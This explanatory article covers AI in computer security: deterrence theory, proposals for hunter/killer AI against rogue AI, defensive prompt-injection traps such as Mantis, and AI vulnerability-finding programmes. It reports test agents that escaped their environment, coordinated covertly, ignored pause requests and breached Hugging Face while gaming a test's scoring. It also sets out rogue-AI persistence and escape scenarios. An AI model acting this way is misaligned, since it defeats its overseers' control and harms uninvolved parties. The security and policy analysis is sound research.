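# Offensive and defensive AI in computer security, and whether attack capability can deter misbehaving AI

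## Background on intrusion, detection and deterrence

Computer security is the work of keeping computers, and the data on them, under their owners' control. Attackers and defenders draw on the same knowledge, since anyone who understands how a program fails can either break into it or fix it. AI systems now break into computers with little human help, and they also find flaws, spot intruders and write fixes. An AI system might also escape human control and do damage across the internet. Some writers propose using attack-capable AI to disable or deter such a system. Whether this could work depends partly on how break-ins happen and partly on what makes a threat change behaviour.

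### One intrusion from start to finish

A hypothetical dental insurer has dentists upload X-rays through its website, which uses another company's program to read the image files. Years ago, a programmer at that company forgot to make the program check the size stated in each file against the file's real size. Nobody notices, because almost every image states its size correctly. The mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in a system that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. Such flaws can last a long time. Heartbleed, a real vulnerability, was in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before a fix circulated in 2014. It left about half a million secure servers open to theft, according to DARPA (2016), the US military's research agency. Analysts cited by DARPA put the average time to find and fix a flaw at ten months.

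A thief studies the image program, notices the missing check and, after weeks of trial and error, builds a file that makes the insurer's server run the thief's commands. That file is an *exploit*, a working method of using a vulnerability. The flaw is a *zero-day* because the program's maker doesn't yet know about it and has issued no fix. Installing every available update would not have protected the insurer from this exploit.

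So far the thief controls one machine full of X-rays, which is not worth much. But an administrator once left a password in a settings file there, and the password opens the database of names, addresses and bank details. Over four nights the thief copies the database out in small pieces.

*Intrusion detection* means watching a computer or network for signs that someone has broken in. The insurer runs a monitoring program that compares each server's traffic with its usual pattern, and the X-ray server usually sends almost nothing to the outside world. On the fourth night the program raises an alarm. The technician on call suspects a faulty backup and spends an hour on that theory before disconnecting the server. By then most of the data has gone. The insurer's staff find the strange image file and send it to the program's maker, who writes a *patch*, a change to the software that closes the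 flaw. Thousands of other customers stay exposed until they install it. Davidson calls this period the "window of vulnerability" in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, a lecture on automated defence, and measures it in days or months.

That leaves *attribution*, which means establishing who or what carried out the attack. The data went to a server that someone rented with a stolen card, and investigators can trace it no further. Large technology companies also have trouble with attribution. In July 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own models four days later, on 20 July. By then, the trade publication The Decoder reported,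 Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to AI agents

Machines first competed at attack and defence without human help in August 2016, at the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven of the original 104 teams reached the final. Each team's machine received the same unfamiliar programs, which contained hidden flaws, and had to find the flaws, exploit them against the other six machines, patch its own copies and keep those copies running. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes more than 95 rounds, in which the organisers passed every patch to the rival machines so that they could try to get round it. Davidson, whose team came second, gives the scoring rule: 100 × availability × security × evaluation. Availability ran from 0 to 1, according to how well the patched software still worked. Security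 was 2 if no rival's exploit succeeded and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 + n/6, where n was the number of rivals the machine successfully exploited. Because the factors multiply, a machine whose patches stopped its own software working scored nothing, however well it attacked. The winner, Mayhem, which Brumley's team built, ranked sixth of seven in both attack and defence, but took the $2 million prize by ranking first in availability. It then entered the human contest at the DEF CON hacker convention and, as DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, had predicted, finished last of fifteen, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555.

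Brumley's explanation of that defeat helps show what has changed since. Mayhem was precise and could run without rest, and it once took a fraction of a second to produce an exploit for a line of code that had baffled a strong human team. But it searched only for the kinds of flaw its builders had programmed it to find, while people had a sense of where to look and could invent new kinds of attack.

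An AI agent closes much of that gap. It combines a large language model, trained on vast amounts of text and computer code, with tools such as a command line, a web browser and a way to write and run programs. Given a goal, the agent plans a step, runs a tool, reads the result and tries again. At the dental insurer, an agent could have spotted the missing check, built the image file, and used the error message to revise the file when the first version failed. It could then have searched the settings files and found the password without anyone having written a rule in advance to look for one there.

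*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), an essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, says AI hacking is well beyond its 2016 level. It argues that an agent is useful to an attacker if it excels in any one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication, even if it does not outdo people in the others. The essay also warns that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch a flaw once it becomes known.

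The Hugging Face intrusion confirmed much of this. The agents had separate assignments and no permission to communicate, but they found a way to leave one another messages. OpenAI reports that they used it to share discoveries and divide the work. They also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity.

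### Two kinds of rogue AI

A *rogue AI* is an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. It may overreach on an assigned task by using means nobody allowed, or it may pursue aims nobody assigned, such as keeping itself running or gathering computing power. One way to tell these cases apart is that, if the task were withdrawn, only a system with its own aims would have a reason to continue.

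The July 2026 intrusion was mostly overreach. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skill with a test called ExploitGym. None of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. The agents rarely gave up, so they looked for answers elsewhere. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside inquiry by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. They found that the agents joined the attack mostly to get past the test's scoring, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

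But OpenAI found that, as the days went on, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. A system with its own aims might also behave this way, and anyone watching from Hugging Face's side would have struggled to tell the difference.

ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press story, used "rogue" in its headline but also quoted doubters. Some pointed out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, so the outcome should not have been very surprising. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, observed that stories about dangerous models help a company that needs to raise money. These are fair reasons to distrust the dramatic framing, but the models did break into the servers of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to any test.

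Other writers reserve the term "rogue AI" for something much worse than overreach. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer considers shutting down the internet as a possible response to a rogue AI that has spread widely through the world's networks. Most proposals to attack or threaten a rogue AI concern this kind of system. Overreach has more ordinary remedies. OpenAI says its incident happened partly because the agents had hard tasks and no safe way to give up, and a developer can change those conditions without attacking the agents.

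### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

The standard theory of deterrence comes from the nuclear age. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in defining deterrence as the combination of credible threats and assurances to keep an adversary from an unwanted act. She distinguishes it from compellence, which tries to change behaviour that has already begun. By that distinction, warning an AI system that has not yet misbehaved is deterrence, while giving an ultimatum to one that has already escaped onto the internet is compellence.

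*Deterrence by denial* discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Suppose the dental insurer patched within hours and kept bank details encrypted on a separate network. A thief who knew this would expect to spend weeks and get only X-rays, and would try somewhere else. The insurer does not need to know who the thief is, and the same defences may stop a thief who cannot be discouraged. *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* (Soesanto, 2022) points out that absorbing an attack and recovering quickly does nothing to discourage that attack, though it may discourage an attacker who has orders to breach the same network again.

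*Deterrence by punishment* discourages an act by threatening to impose a cost afterwards. The cost might be prison or economic sanctions, or it might be a *hack-back*, which means breaking into or disrupting the attacker's systems in response to an attack. Following Schelling, Lonergan sets out what such a threat requires, and each requirement can fail separately:

- The target must perceive the threat. A thief who has never heard of the law against the theft will not weigh it.
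- The target must care about the cost. Most thieves mind prison, but few will mind losing a server they rented with someone else's card.
- The target must believe the threat, which means believing both that the other side can carry it out and that it will.
- The target must expect to be spared if it complies. This is *assurance*, a credible promise that whoever complies will not be attacked anyway. A thief who expects prison in either case may as well take the money.

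Lonergan adds that these requirements can conflict. For example, a defender can make a threat of computer attack believable by demonstrating a zero-day, but doing so shows the target what to patch.

Attribution affects both belief and assurance. An attacker has reason to hope it will escape if the defender often cannot identify who is responsible, and innocent parties are not safe if the defender often blames the wrong one. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a "robot insurgency", participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and faced a massive cyberattack that the government could not attribute to anyone. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. RAND ran the scenario four times with different participants, and attribution emerged as a key need. An exercise like this is better evidence of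 what officials would ask for first than of how a real attack would unfold.

There is little evidence on how well deterrence works in computing, even against human attackers. Soesanto, a cyber-defence researcher at ETH Zürich, argues that scholars have mostly borrowed ideas from other kinds of conflict, without access to operational data, and that nobody has fully investigated whether deterrence works in cyberspace. Publications on the subject fell from 759 in 2018 to 368 in 2021. Proposals to deter an AI system by threatening to hack it therefore draw on a theory that is still unsettled in its closest application, deterring human hackers.

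### Testing, disabling and threatening

The debate over attack-capable AI often runs together three uses that have little in common beyond the tools.

People can use offensive AI to test their own systems. The owner agrees to the attack, and the AI's findings go to the people who will fix the flaws. This is already ordinary business. In June 2025, according to Schneier on Security, the AI company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a service through which outsiders report flaws to companies, after submitting over 1,000 vulnerabilities in a few months. Such testing carries risk, since the Hugging Face intrusion began as a test.

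Disabling a rogue AI is harder, because the attacker has to find the target, possibly in many copies on other people's machines, and stop it from running. The attack can work whether or not the target knows about it, understands it or cares. A small precedent dates from the 1970s, when a self-spreading program called Reaper deleted another called Creeper, in what Soesanto counts as the first case of its kind. The modern proposal, which Vermeer calls speculative, is hunter/killer AI that would seek out and destroy copies of a rogue AI.

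Whether a threat deters a rogue AI depends on what the AI perceives, values and believes, and a threat that works is never carried out. A secret weapon might be able to disable a rogue AI without deterring it, while a well-publicized one might deter for years and then fail when used. Evidence that a weapon can disable an AI is therefore poor evidence that it can deter one, and vice versa. The thousand flaws XBOW found show that AI can find vulnerabilities in the websites of companies that invited it to look. They do not show that it could track down every copy of a program in hiding, and they have no bearing on whether such a program would heed a warning.

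Writers hold three views on what to do with this capability. Some want AI that can attack a rogue AI, to disable it or keep it in check. Others would rather build AI that finds flaws, detects intruders and repairs systems. A third group thinks that building AI capable of attack adds to the danger. They disagree on five questions: whether an attacker must be as capable as its target; how relevant the comparison with biological infection is, given that a virus can kill a far more complex host; whether AI now helps attackers or defenders more; whether the threat of attack can deter an AI system; and whether threats of sabotage between states, as in the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would deter a race for AI dominance or escalate it.

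## The case for AI that attacks rogue AI

Supporters of attack-capable AI have in mind a rogue AI that people can't simply turn off, because they don't know which machines it is running on and can't reach the switches. It has copied itself onto rented servers in several countries, neglected office machines, and home computers whose owners haven't noticed. Turning off one machine leaves the others running, and they can make new copies. RAND's "robot insurgency" exercise was based on an imagined threat of this kind.

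People may be too slow to chase a rogue AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that some incidents could unfold faster than humans can make decisions. OpenAI took four days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models, and a system trying to hide would presumably take longer to identify.

A rogue AI might return even after a successful emergency response. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from threat neutralisation, which removes it. He imagines a rogue AI that splits up its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and stores the pieces on consumer devices. It leaves behind a small program that monitors the news for signs that the authorities are relaxing their emergency measures, then reassembles the AI. The AI would run slowly, but it would have information about how its first attempt failed.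 Gruetzemacher thinks the only sure way to prevent this is to leave some or all of the emergency measures in place indefinitely. Replacing the affected networks and computers would be almost as sure, but he doubts that anyone would pay for it unless the damage had already been enormous.

Finding a rogue AI requires entering and searching the machines it has infected. Supporters argue that only another AI could do this quickly enough and in enough places, and that it could leave everything else on those machines alone.

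### Hunter/killer AI and digital vermin

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assesses the idea of using AI to attack a rogue AI in some detail, without advocating it. He considers only the worst cases, in which the rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, and is known to pose a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. In these cases, the AI can affect the physical world as well as computers, and it can survive without human maintainers.

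Vermeer also considers only measures that could have global reach and that the United States could take alone and at short notice. That excludes cutting the power to a particular data centre, as well as attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. His findings therefore have little bearing on an incident like the one in July 2026, which defenders stopped by ordinary means.

Vermeer compares AI tools with two blunter options. One is to detonate nuclear warheads in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. A single warhead would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, and he estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 of them. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, so the most important data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could also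 mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

The other option is to shut down the internet, by disrupting the systems that route traffic and look up addresses or by physically disconnecting the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 of those places and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and a capable AI might find the routes that were left. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would lose their connections too. A successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

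An AI tool seems less destructive than these options. *How to kill a rogue AI*, a Vox article on the paper, places the tool at the low end of a scale of collateral damage but calls the ranking arguable. Vermeer describes two versions, which differ in what they do when they reach an infected machine.

*Digital vermin* are self-spreading programs that would compete with a rogue AI for computing resources. The idea comes from Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist, who had imagined digital organisms escaping from a simulation and going "feral". Vermeer compares the world's computers to an ecosystem, the rogue AI to an invasive species, and the vermin to a pest that people release on purpose. The vermin would break into machines, run useless calculations and spread, leaving the AI less computing power wherever it went. They could do this without finding or recognising the AI, but they would have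 to be able to break into new systems, stay there, and modify themselves to suit unfamiliar machines and survive the AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would also have a kill switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards. Vermeer treats the switch as optional because the rogue AI might discover and use it, though without one the vermin might remain after the AI was defeated.

*Hunter/killer AI*, which would destroy the rogue AI's copies instead of starving them, needs the same ability to break into computers and stay there. It must also be able to disrupt or remove an adaptive opponent with substantial computing power, and remain under human control or reliably share human aims. Vermeer doubts that one system can meet both of these last two requirements.

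He does see one large advantage for the hunter, which is access to more computing power. A rogue AI would probably have to steal computing power from scattered devices, breaking through defences each time, while a government could give the hunter whole data centres. This might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control. The argument assumes that more computing power means more capability, and it is weaker against an AI that has already captured a data centre. But the hunter might not need to match the rogue AI's general ability if one exploitable weakness is enough.

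Vermeer concludes that AI tools are more likely to work than his other options, but he calls them highly speculative. Nobody can yet specify most of the technical requirements for digital vermin. Both tools would also have to get into machines that the rogue AI already controls, and it may have fixed the vulnerabilities it used to get in. Someone building a hunter today would not know what software its target ran on, how the target hid or how fast it changed.

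### Turning an attacker's reading against it

Hunter/killer AI remains hypothetical, but researchers have tested a more modest attack called *prompt injection*. The attacker plants text where an AI will read it and take it as an instruction. Criminals use this against people's AI assistants, and in 2024 two groups of researchers showed that defenders could use it against AI attackers.

The method works because an attacking agent learns about its target mainly by reading the replies it gets, and whoever controls the target controls much of what the agent reads. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) explains that agents rely so heavily on the text they observe that misleading text can redirect them without any change to the underlying model.

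*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a defence called Mantis, built on this principle. If the dental insurer had installed it, Mantis would have set up a decoy, such as a file server that lets anyone log in, beside the real website. Customers would have no reason to go there, but an attacking agent would find the decoy when it first surveyed the system and would probably try it early because it looked easy. Mantis waits until the agent breaks into the decoy, because a break-in is good evidence of bad intent and the researchers found that agents were easier to manipulate once they had made some progress. The decoy's reply then includes a planted instruction that is invisible on a person's screen but present in the raw text the agent reads. The instruction is worded to look like the next step in the agent's attack.

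The defender chooses what that step does. In a *counterstrike*, the agent runs a command that gives the defender control of the machine the agent is working from. In a *tarpit*, the agent enters an endless maze of fake folders whose names suggest valuable secrets. It keeps searching while its operator pays for the computing. The agents in the experiments never turned back, though a person would soon notice that the maze had no end.

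Pasquini and his co-authors tested Mantis against three attacking agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024. The targets were three "very easy" machines from HackTheBox, a training service for hackers. They chose easy machines to make the defender's task harder, since an agent that finds the real flaw quickly has less time to fall for a decoy. Without Mantis, the best agent succeeded in at least 90% of attempts on each machine. With Mantis, attackers succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the defence achieved its aim, either a counterstrike or a tarpit, in about 95% of runs.

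Heckel (2024), in *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, a master's dissertation at the University of Cambridge, compared different kinds of planted text. He put a decoy beside a vulnerable machine and tried each text three times on agents running GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Mistral Large 2. He then repeated the trials after warning the agents that they might meet a prompt injection. The totals across the three models were:

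| What the planted text did | Success without a warning | Success after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to stop because its attack was wrong | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Gave the agent a command to run | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Offered a fake attack tool that was really a trap | 6.5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

These are small numbers, and one trial counted as half a success, but the moral appeals clearly did badly. Agents noticed the odd message and went on to attack something else. The fake tool worked because it offered the agents a way to do what they were already trying to do. Heckel compares the agents to unskilled hackers who will run any code they find. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to disable a rogue AI, because the trap doesn't depend on the AI having a conscience or heeding a threat.

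### Whether the trap still works

Heckel predicted that progress against prompt injection would weaken the simpler traps, and results from the models of 2026 mostly support his prediction. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested a counterstrike closely resembling Mantis against eight attacking agents. The decoy told the agent that it needed a secret key to continue, in the hope that the agent would hand over the key to its own AI service. This worked in 9 of 48 runs. It never worked in the 18 runs that used Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5, and *AgentTrap* reports that these models recognised an attempt to steal credentials and refused. All nine successes came from the 30 runs that used two versions of DeepSeek-V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the decoy worked twice as often on the smaller version as on the larger.

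The model was only part of the explanation. Each agent ran on only one model, either Claude or DeepSeek, and all nine successes involved two of the five DeepSeek agents. One of the other three, Strix, was safe because its developers had put its attack tools in a sealed environment that cannot reach the key, so fooling the model would not have helped the defender. Pasquini and his co-authors had warned in 2024 that a careful attacker could isolate the machine its agent runs on.

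The decoy also did little to protect the real target. Attacks on the genuine flaw succeeded in 95.8% of runs with no defence and in 79.2% with AgentTrap.

Models show a similar division in tests outside computer intrusion. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 real injections aimed at AI coding assistants and replayed them against five current models. Four models obeyed none of them, while GPT-5.6-luna, a small and fast model, obeyed eight. But those injections were fixed texts, and a determined attacker can revise a text until it works. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the strongest of these adaptive attacks could still fool even the most robust models. Models whose weights anyone can download, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, resisted poorly.

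Planted text therefore remains a usable weapon in 2026, mainly against weaker models and carelessly built agents. It could still matter against one kind of rogue AI that Gruetzemacher describes, a swarm of modest agents that is dangerous because there are so many of them and they keep copying themselves. A swarm running on a downloadable model might be quite easy to trap. The AI in Vermeer's scenario, which people would most want to stop, would probably be far more capable and so harder to trap.

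Many defenders have moved to traps that plant no instructions. *Optional Traps* (2026) uses ordinary fake files and a fake password, so that the defence does not depend on how a particular model reacts to hidden commands. Mantis's lead author, Pasquini, has made a similar move. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that require the attacker to supply something, such as a written reason for a change, before releasing a supposed secret. The wording of the answer helps to identify the model that wrote it. The method picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90% of the time, but it does not stop the attack.

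Any decoy, with or without hidden instructions, works only if the attacker comes to it. A rogue AI that stays idle on a stranger's laptop would never read the planted text. A counterstrike also captures only the machine that one agent was using, which may be one of thousands. The experiments support the claim that software can turn an attacking AI's own actions against it, but they offer much less support for the claim that an AI could hunt down every copy.

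### How much freedom a hunter needs

The main objection to hunter/killer AI is that an effective hunter might be as dangerous as the system it hunts. The rogue AI can go anywhere, rewrite itself and act without asking permission. A hunter that has to wait for approval, or stay off certain networks, gives its opponent time and places to hide. If people remove those restrictions, they release a second AI that breaks into computers and resists removal, and they can only trust that its training will keep it safe.

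Vermeer raises this objection himself. He suggests pairing the hunter with a guardrail AI to keep it in check, but concedes that the guardrails might make the hunter too weak to compete. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper for RAND before publication, writes that an effective hunter will likely need to be "as unconstrained as the rogue AI".

Gruetzemacher also disagrees with Vermeer about when to use a hunter. Vermeer suggests sending in the AI tools first, then shutting down parts of the internet to stop whatever survives from spreading. Gruetzemacher would first contain the rogue AI by cutting off the data centres, networks or power it depends on, because someone with access to the switches can do this faster than a hunter can. He would use a hunter mainly to clean up afterwards. He seems undecided about how drastic a step using one would be. In his summary, he lists "countermeasure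 AI" among the mildest responses, next to closer monitoring, but in a footnote he places Vermeer's tools one level higher, with network shutdowns.

Supporters can reply that a hunter may not need every kind of freedom. People could build a narrow tool that stops working after a week unless someone renews it, and limit it to machines whose owners have agreed or that a court has named. They could also restrict it to finding one particular model, stopping it and reporting back, with no ability to rewrite itself or take on other tasks. These limits fit Vermeer's own definition of tool AI as narrow systems whose capacity to act independently has been removed or restricted, though that definition is hard to reconcile with the adaptable hunter he goes on to describe.

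There is some evidence that a tightly limited tool can do well against a capable attacker. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had AI agents study a web application before any attack and plan a set of decoys for it. During the attack, the defence used no AI. A *router*, a piece of fixed code, monitored each visitor. Once a visitor touched a decoy or behaved in certain other suspicious ways, the router sent all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without this defence and in 5 of 40 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, went from 20 of 40 to none, although nine of its runs against the defence were invalid. A further version, in which an AI invented new decoys during the attack, did not do significantly better against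 ARTEX, though the simpler version had left little room for improvement.

The router's limits on place and function do little to weaken it, because it only has to protect the place where it is installed. A hunter has to search for the rogue AI, so each limit gives the AI a way to survive. Dormant pieces can outlast a hunter that expires after a week. If the hunter can run only on machines whose owners consent, the rogue AI can hide on any other machine. A hunter that recognises only one model may miss a copy that has altered itself. The reply is therefore weakest in the first days of a crisis, when the rogue AI is still moving and Vermeer would use the hunter.

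The case is stronger in Gruetzemacher's version, where containment comes first. A slow, restricted tool has time to work if the rogue AI cannot spread or coordinate. But a network shutdown would also stop the hunter AI from moving between machines, so technicians or owners would have to install it on each one. It would then resemble a thorough antivirus scan more than a predator. Such a tool would be much safer to build, but it would do much less than supporters wanted, because other measures would have to handle the emergency itself.

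Some researchers would focus on preventing rogue AI, so that no hunter is needed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposes that governments track advanced AI chips and monitor the data centres that use them, so that they can halt dangerous work before it produces a rogue system. The paper warns that controlling a dangerous AI after its release would take much more invasive measures and "may not be possible at all". Vermeer likewise concludes that the lack of good weapons makes prevention more important. Supporters of a hunter can agree and still want one in reserve. Barnett and his colleagues found that most plans for a halt relied on some technology that was far from ready, such as chips that can prove where they are. If prevention fails,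 the choice may be between an unproven hunter and Vermeer's blunter options.

### Other people's machines

A hunter would also have to enter computers that belong to innocent people. Suppose the rogue AI has copied itself onto the dental insurer's X-ray server. To remove the copy, the hunter must break into the server, take enough control to stop programs, and delete files. The insurer has not agreed to this and may not know that either AI is there. If the hunter deletes the wrong files, dentists lose their X-rays. Digital vermin would be worse for the insurer, because they work by using up the server's capacity, which the insurer's own programs also need.

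A private company that attacked a rogue AI would be hacking back, which is probably a crime in most places. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids breaking into or damaging other people's computers without authorisation. It exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work, but not victims who strike back. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2017 and 2019 to give victims a limited defence, but neither became law. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime, also requires its members to outlaw unauthorised access.

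The researchers who build counterstrikes take the legal and ethical problems seriously. The 2024 Mantis paper kept its experiments to isolated machines because of these problems, and offered the tarpit partly because it avoids them. In November 2026, Pasquini and colleagues still judged that methods of taking over an attacker's machine are "not generally applicable", because they can count as hack-back. They were writing about machines that attackers use, and a counterstrike is harder to justify when the machine belongs to another victim.

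Governments have more freedom to act. In 2021 a US court allowed the FBI to enter hundreds of privately owned email servers and delete a backdoor that hackers had left there, often before the owners knew about it. Agents removed only one known kind of malicious file and did not fix the underlying vulnerability or look for anything else. The operation is a useful precedent for AI that hunts rogue AI within strict limits, but a poor one for AI that chooses its own targets, because a judge cannot review a list of targets that doesn't exist yet.

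An American court also cannot authorize a break-in to a server in Brazil or Germany. Gruetzemacher observes that a rogue AI entrenched around the world would require either international coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". A government that found a foreign hunter AI breaking into its hospitals and power companies might not believe, in the middle of a crisis, that it was meant to help, and might reasonably attack it. Vermeer chose options that the United States could carry out alone because he assumed there would be no time to negotiate. He concludes that governments should plan beforehand. For a hunter AI, that would mean agreeing on whose machines it may enter, who can stop it and who pays for the damage.

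## The case for AI that finds flaws, detects intruders and repairs systems

A hunter AI causes legal and diplomatic trouble because it has to enter other people's machines. Owners can repair their own servers without a warrant or treaty, and without knowing who might attack them. If a dental insurer fixes a flaw in its image program, a file that exploits the flaw stops working, whether it comes from a thief, a spy or a rogue AI. Unlike a threat of punishment, the repair works whatever the attacker believes or cares about.

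Defensive AI is useful immediately, whereas a hunter, an AI built to attack rogue AI, would go unused until a catastrophe, and nobody could test it beforehand against its real target. In the meantime, repairs protect the insurer from ordinary criminals and leave a future rogue AI fewer ways to spread. They would also leave a hunter fewer ways in, which is a problem for anyone who wants both. The case for defence depends on detection as well as repair, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

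### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

An AI agent searching for the insurer's flaw would read the image program's code, looking for places where the program uses a stranger's input without checking it. It might also try *fuzzing*, feeding the program huge numbers of malformed inputs to see which ones make it crash. Suppose it finds the missing size check.

To test its suspicion, the agent makes a file with a false size and opens it in an isolated copy of the program. If the copy malfunctions, the flaw is real. Someone still has to work out whether an outsider could get such a file to the program, how much damage the file could do, and whether another researcher has already reported the flaw.

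The patch may be one line that rejects any file whose stated size is wrong, but testing it takes longer. The tests must check that the malicious file now fails and that everything that used to work still does. If one old brand of X-ray machine has always stated its sizes slightly wrong, the new line will reject every image from those machines. Mayhem won the Cyber Grand Challenge largely by avoiding mistakes of this kind. AI-written patches can also introduce new security flaws, according to research cited in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

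The maker then publishes the patch, and every customer has to install it. Publishing it is risky because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. For this reason, people who find flaws usually keep the details private for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch comes out, whichever is sooner.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

DARPA tested the first four steps in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams entered AI systems to find and patch them. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs and supplied patches for 11 of those. Each task cost about $152 on average. The contest did not test the last step, because no customer had to install the patches.

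Results outside the contest have come more slowly. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic was withholding the model from the public for lack of safeguards against misuse. It also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Their *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes to accept, are often volunteers.

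Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, gives the early and discouraging figure of 75 flaws patched out of 530 reported. This covers only open-source flaws rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's later headline figures include every severity, so the fair comparison is with the all-severity count for 22 May, which Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures are on the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

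| Date and severity | Reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026, high and critical only | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 22 May 2026, all severities | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026, all severities | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled in just over five months, but the number without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers have not yet heard about many others. The models had flagged 37,966 suspected flaws by November, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376.

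Anthropic gave three explanations for the low count in May: most of the 90-day periods had barely begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the repairs were overloaded. Some had asked the company to send reports more slowly. The first explanation is weaker now, because even if all 629 patches went to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have no known patch. Some of the reports were probably mistaken, though, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them without outside review, at the maintainers' request.

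Critics doubt the figures as well as the pace. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. In September the dashboard showed 421 flaws patched and the ledger showed 202. By November the dashboard showed 629 and the ledger only 217, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which employs Garrity, sells information about vulnerabilities. It compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 suspected flaws, which is unfair because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. But Anthropic's own two counts differ, which is a good reason to treat 629 as approximate.

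Garrity also questions how serious the flaws are. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic says outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but that share includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. According to VulnCheck, attackers are known to have used only 2 of 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or may have been repaired before attackers could use them.

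Repairs go faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for checking their own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. By July, according to The Hacker News, Glasswing's partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

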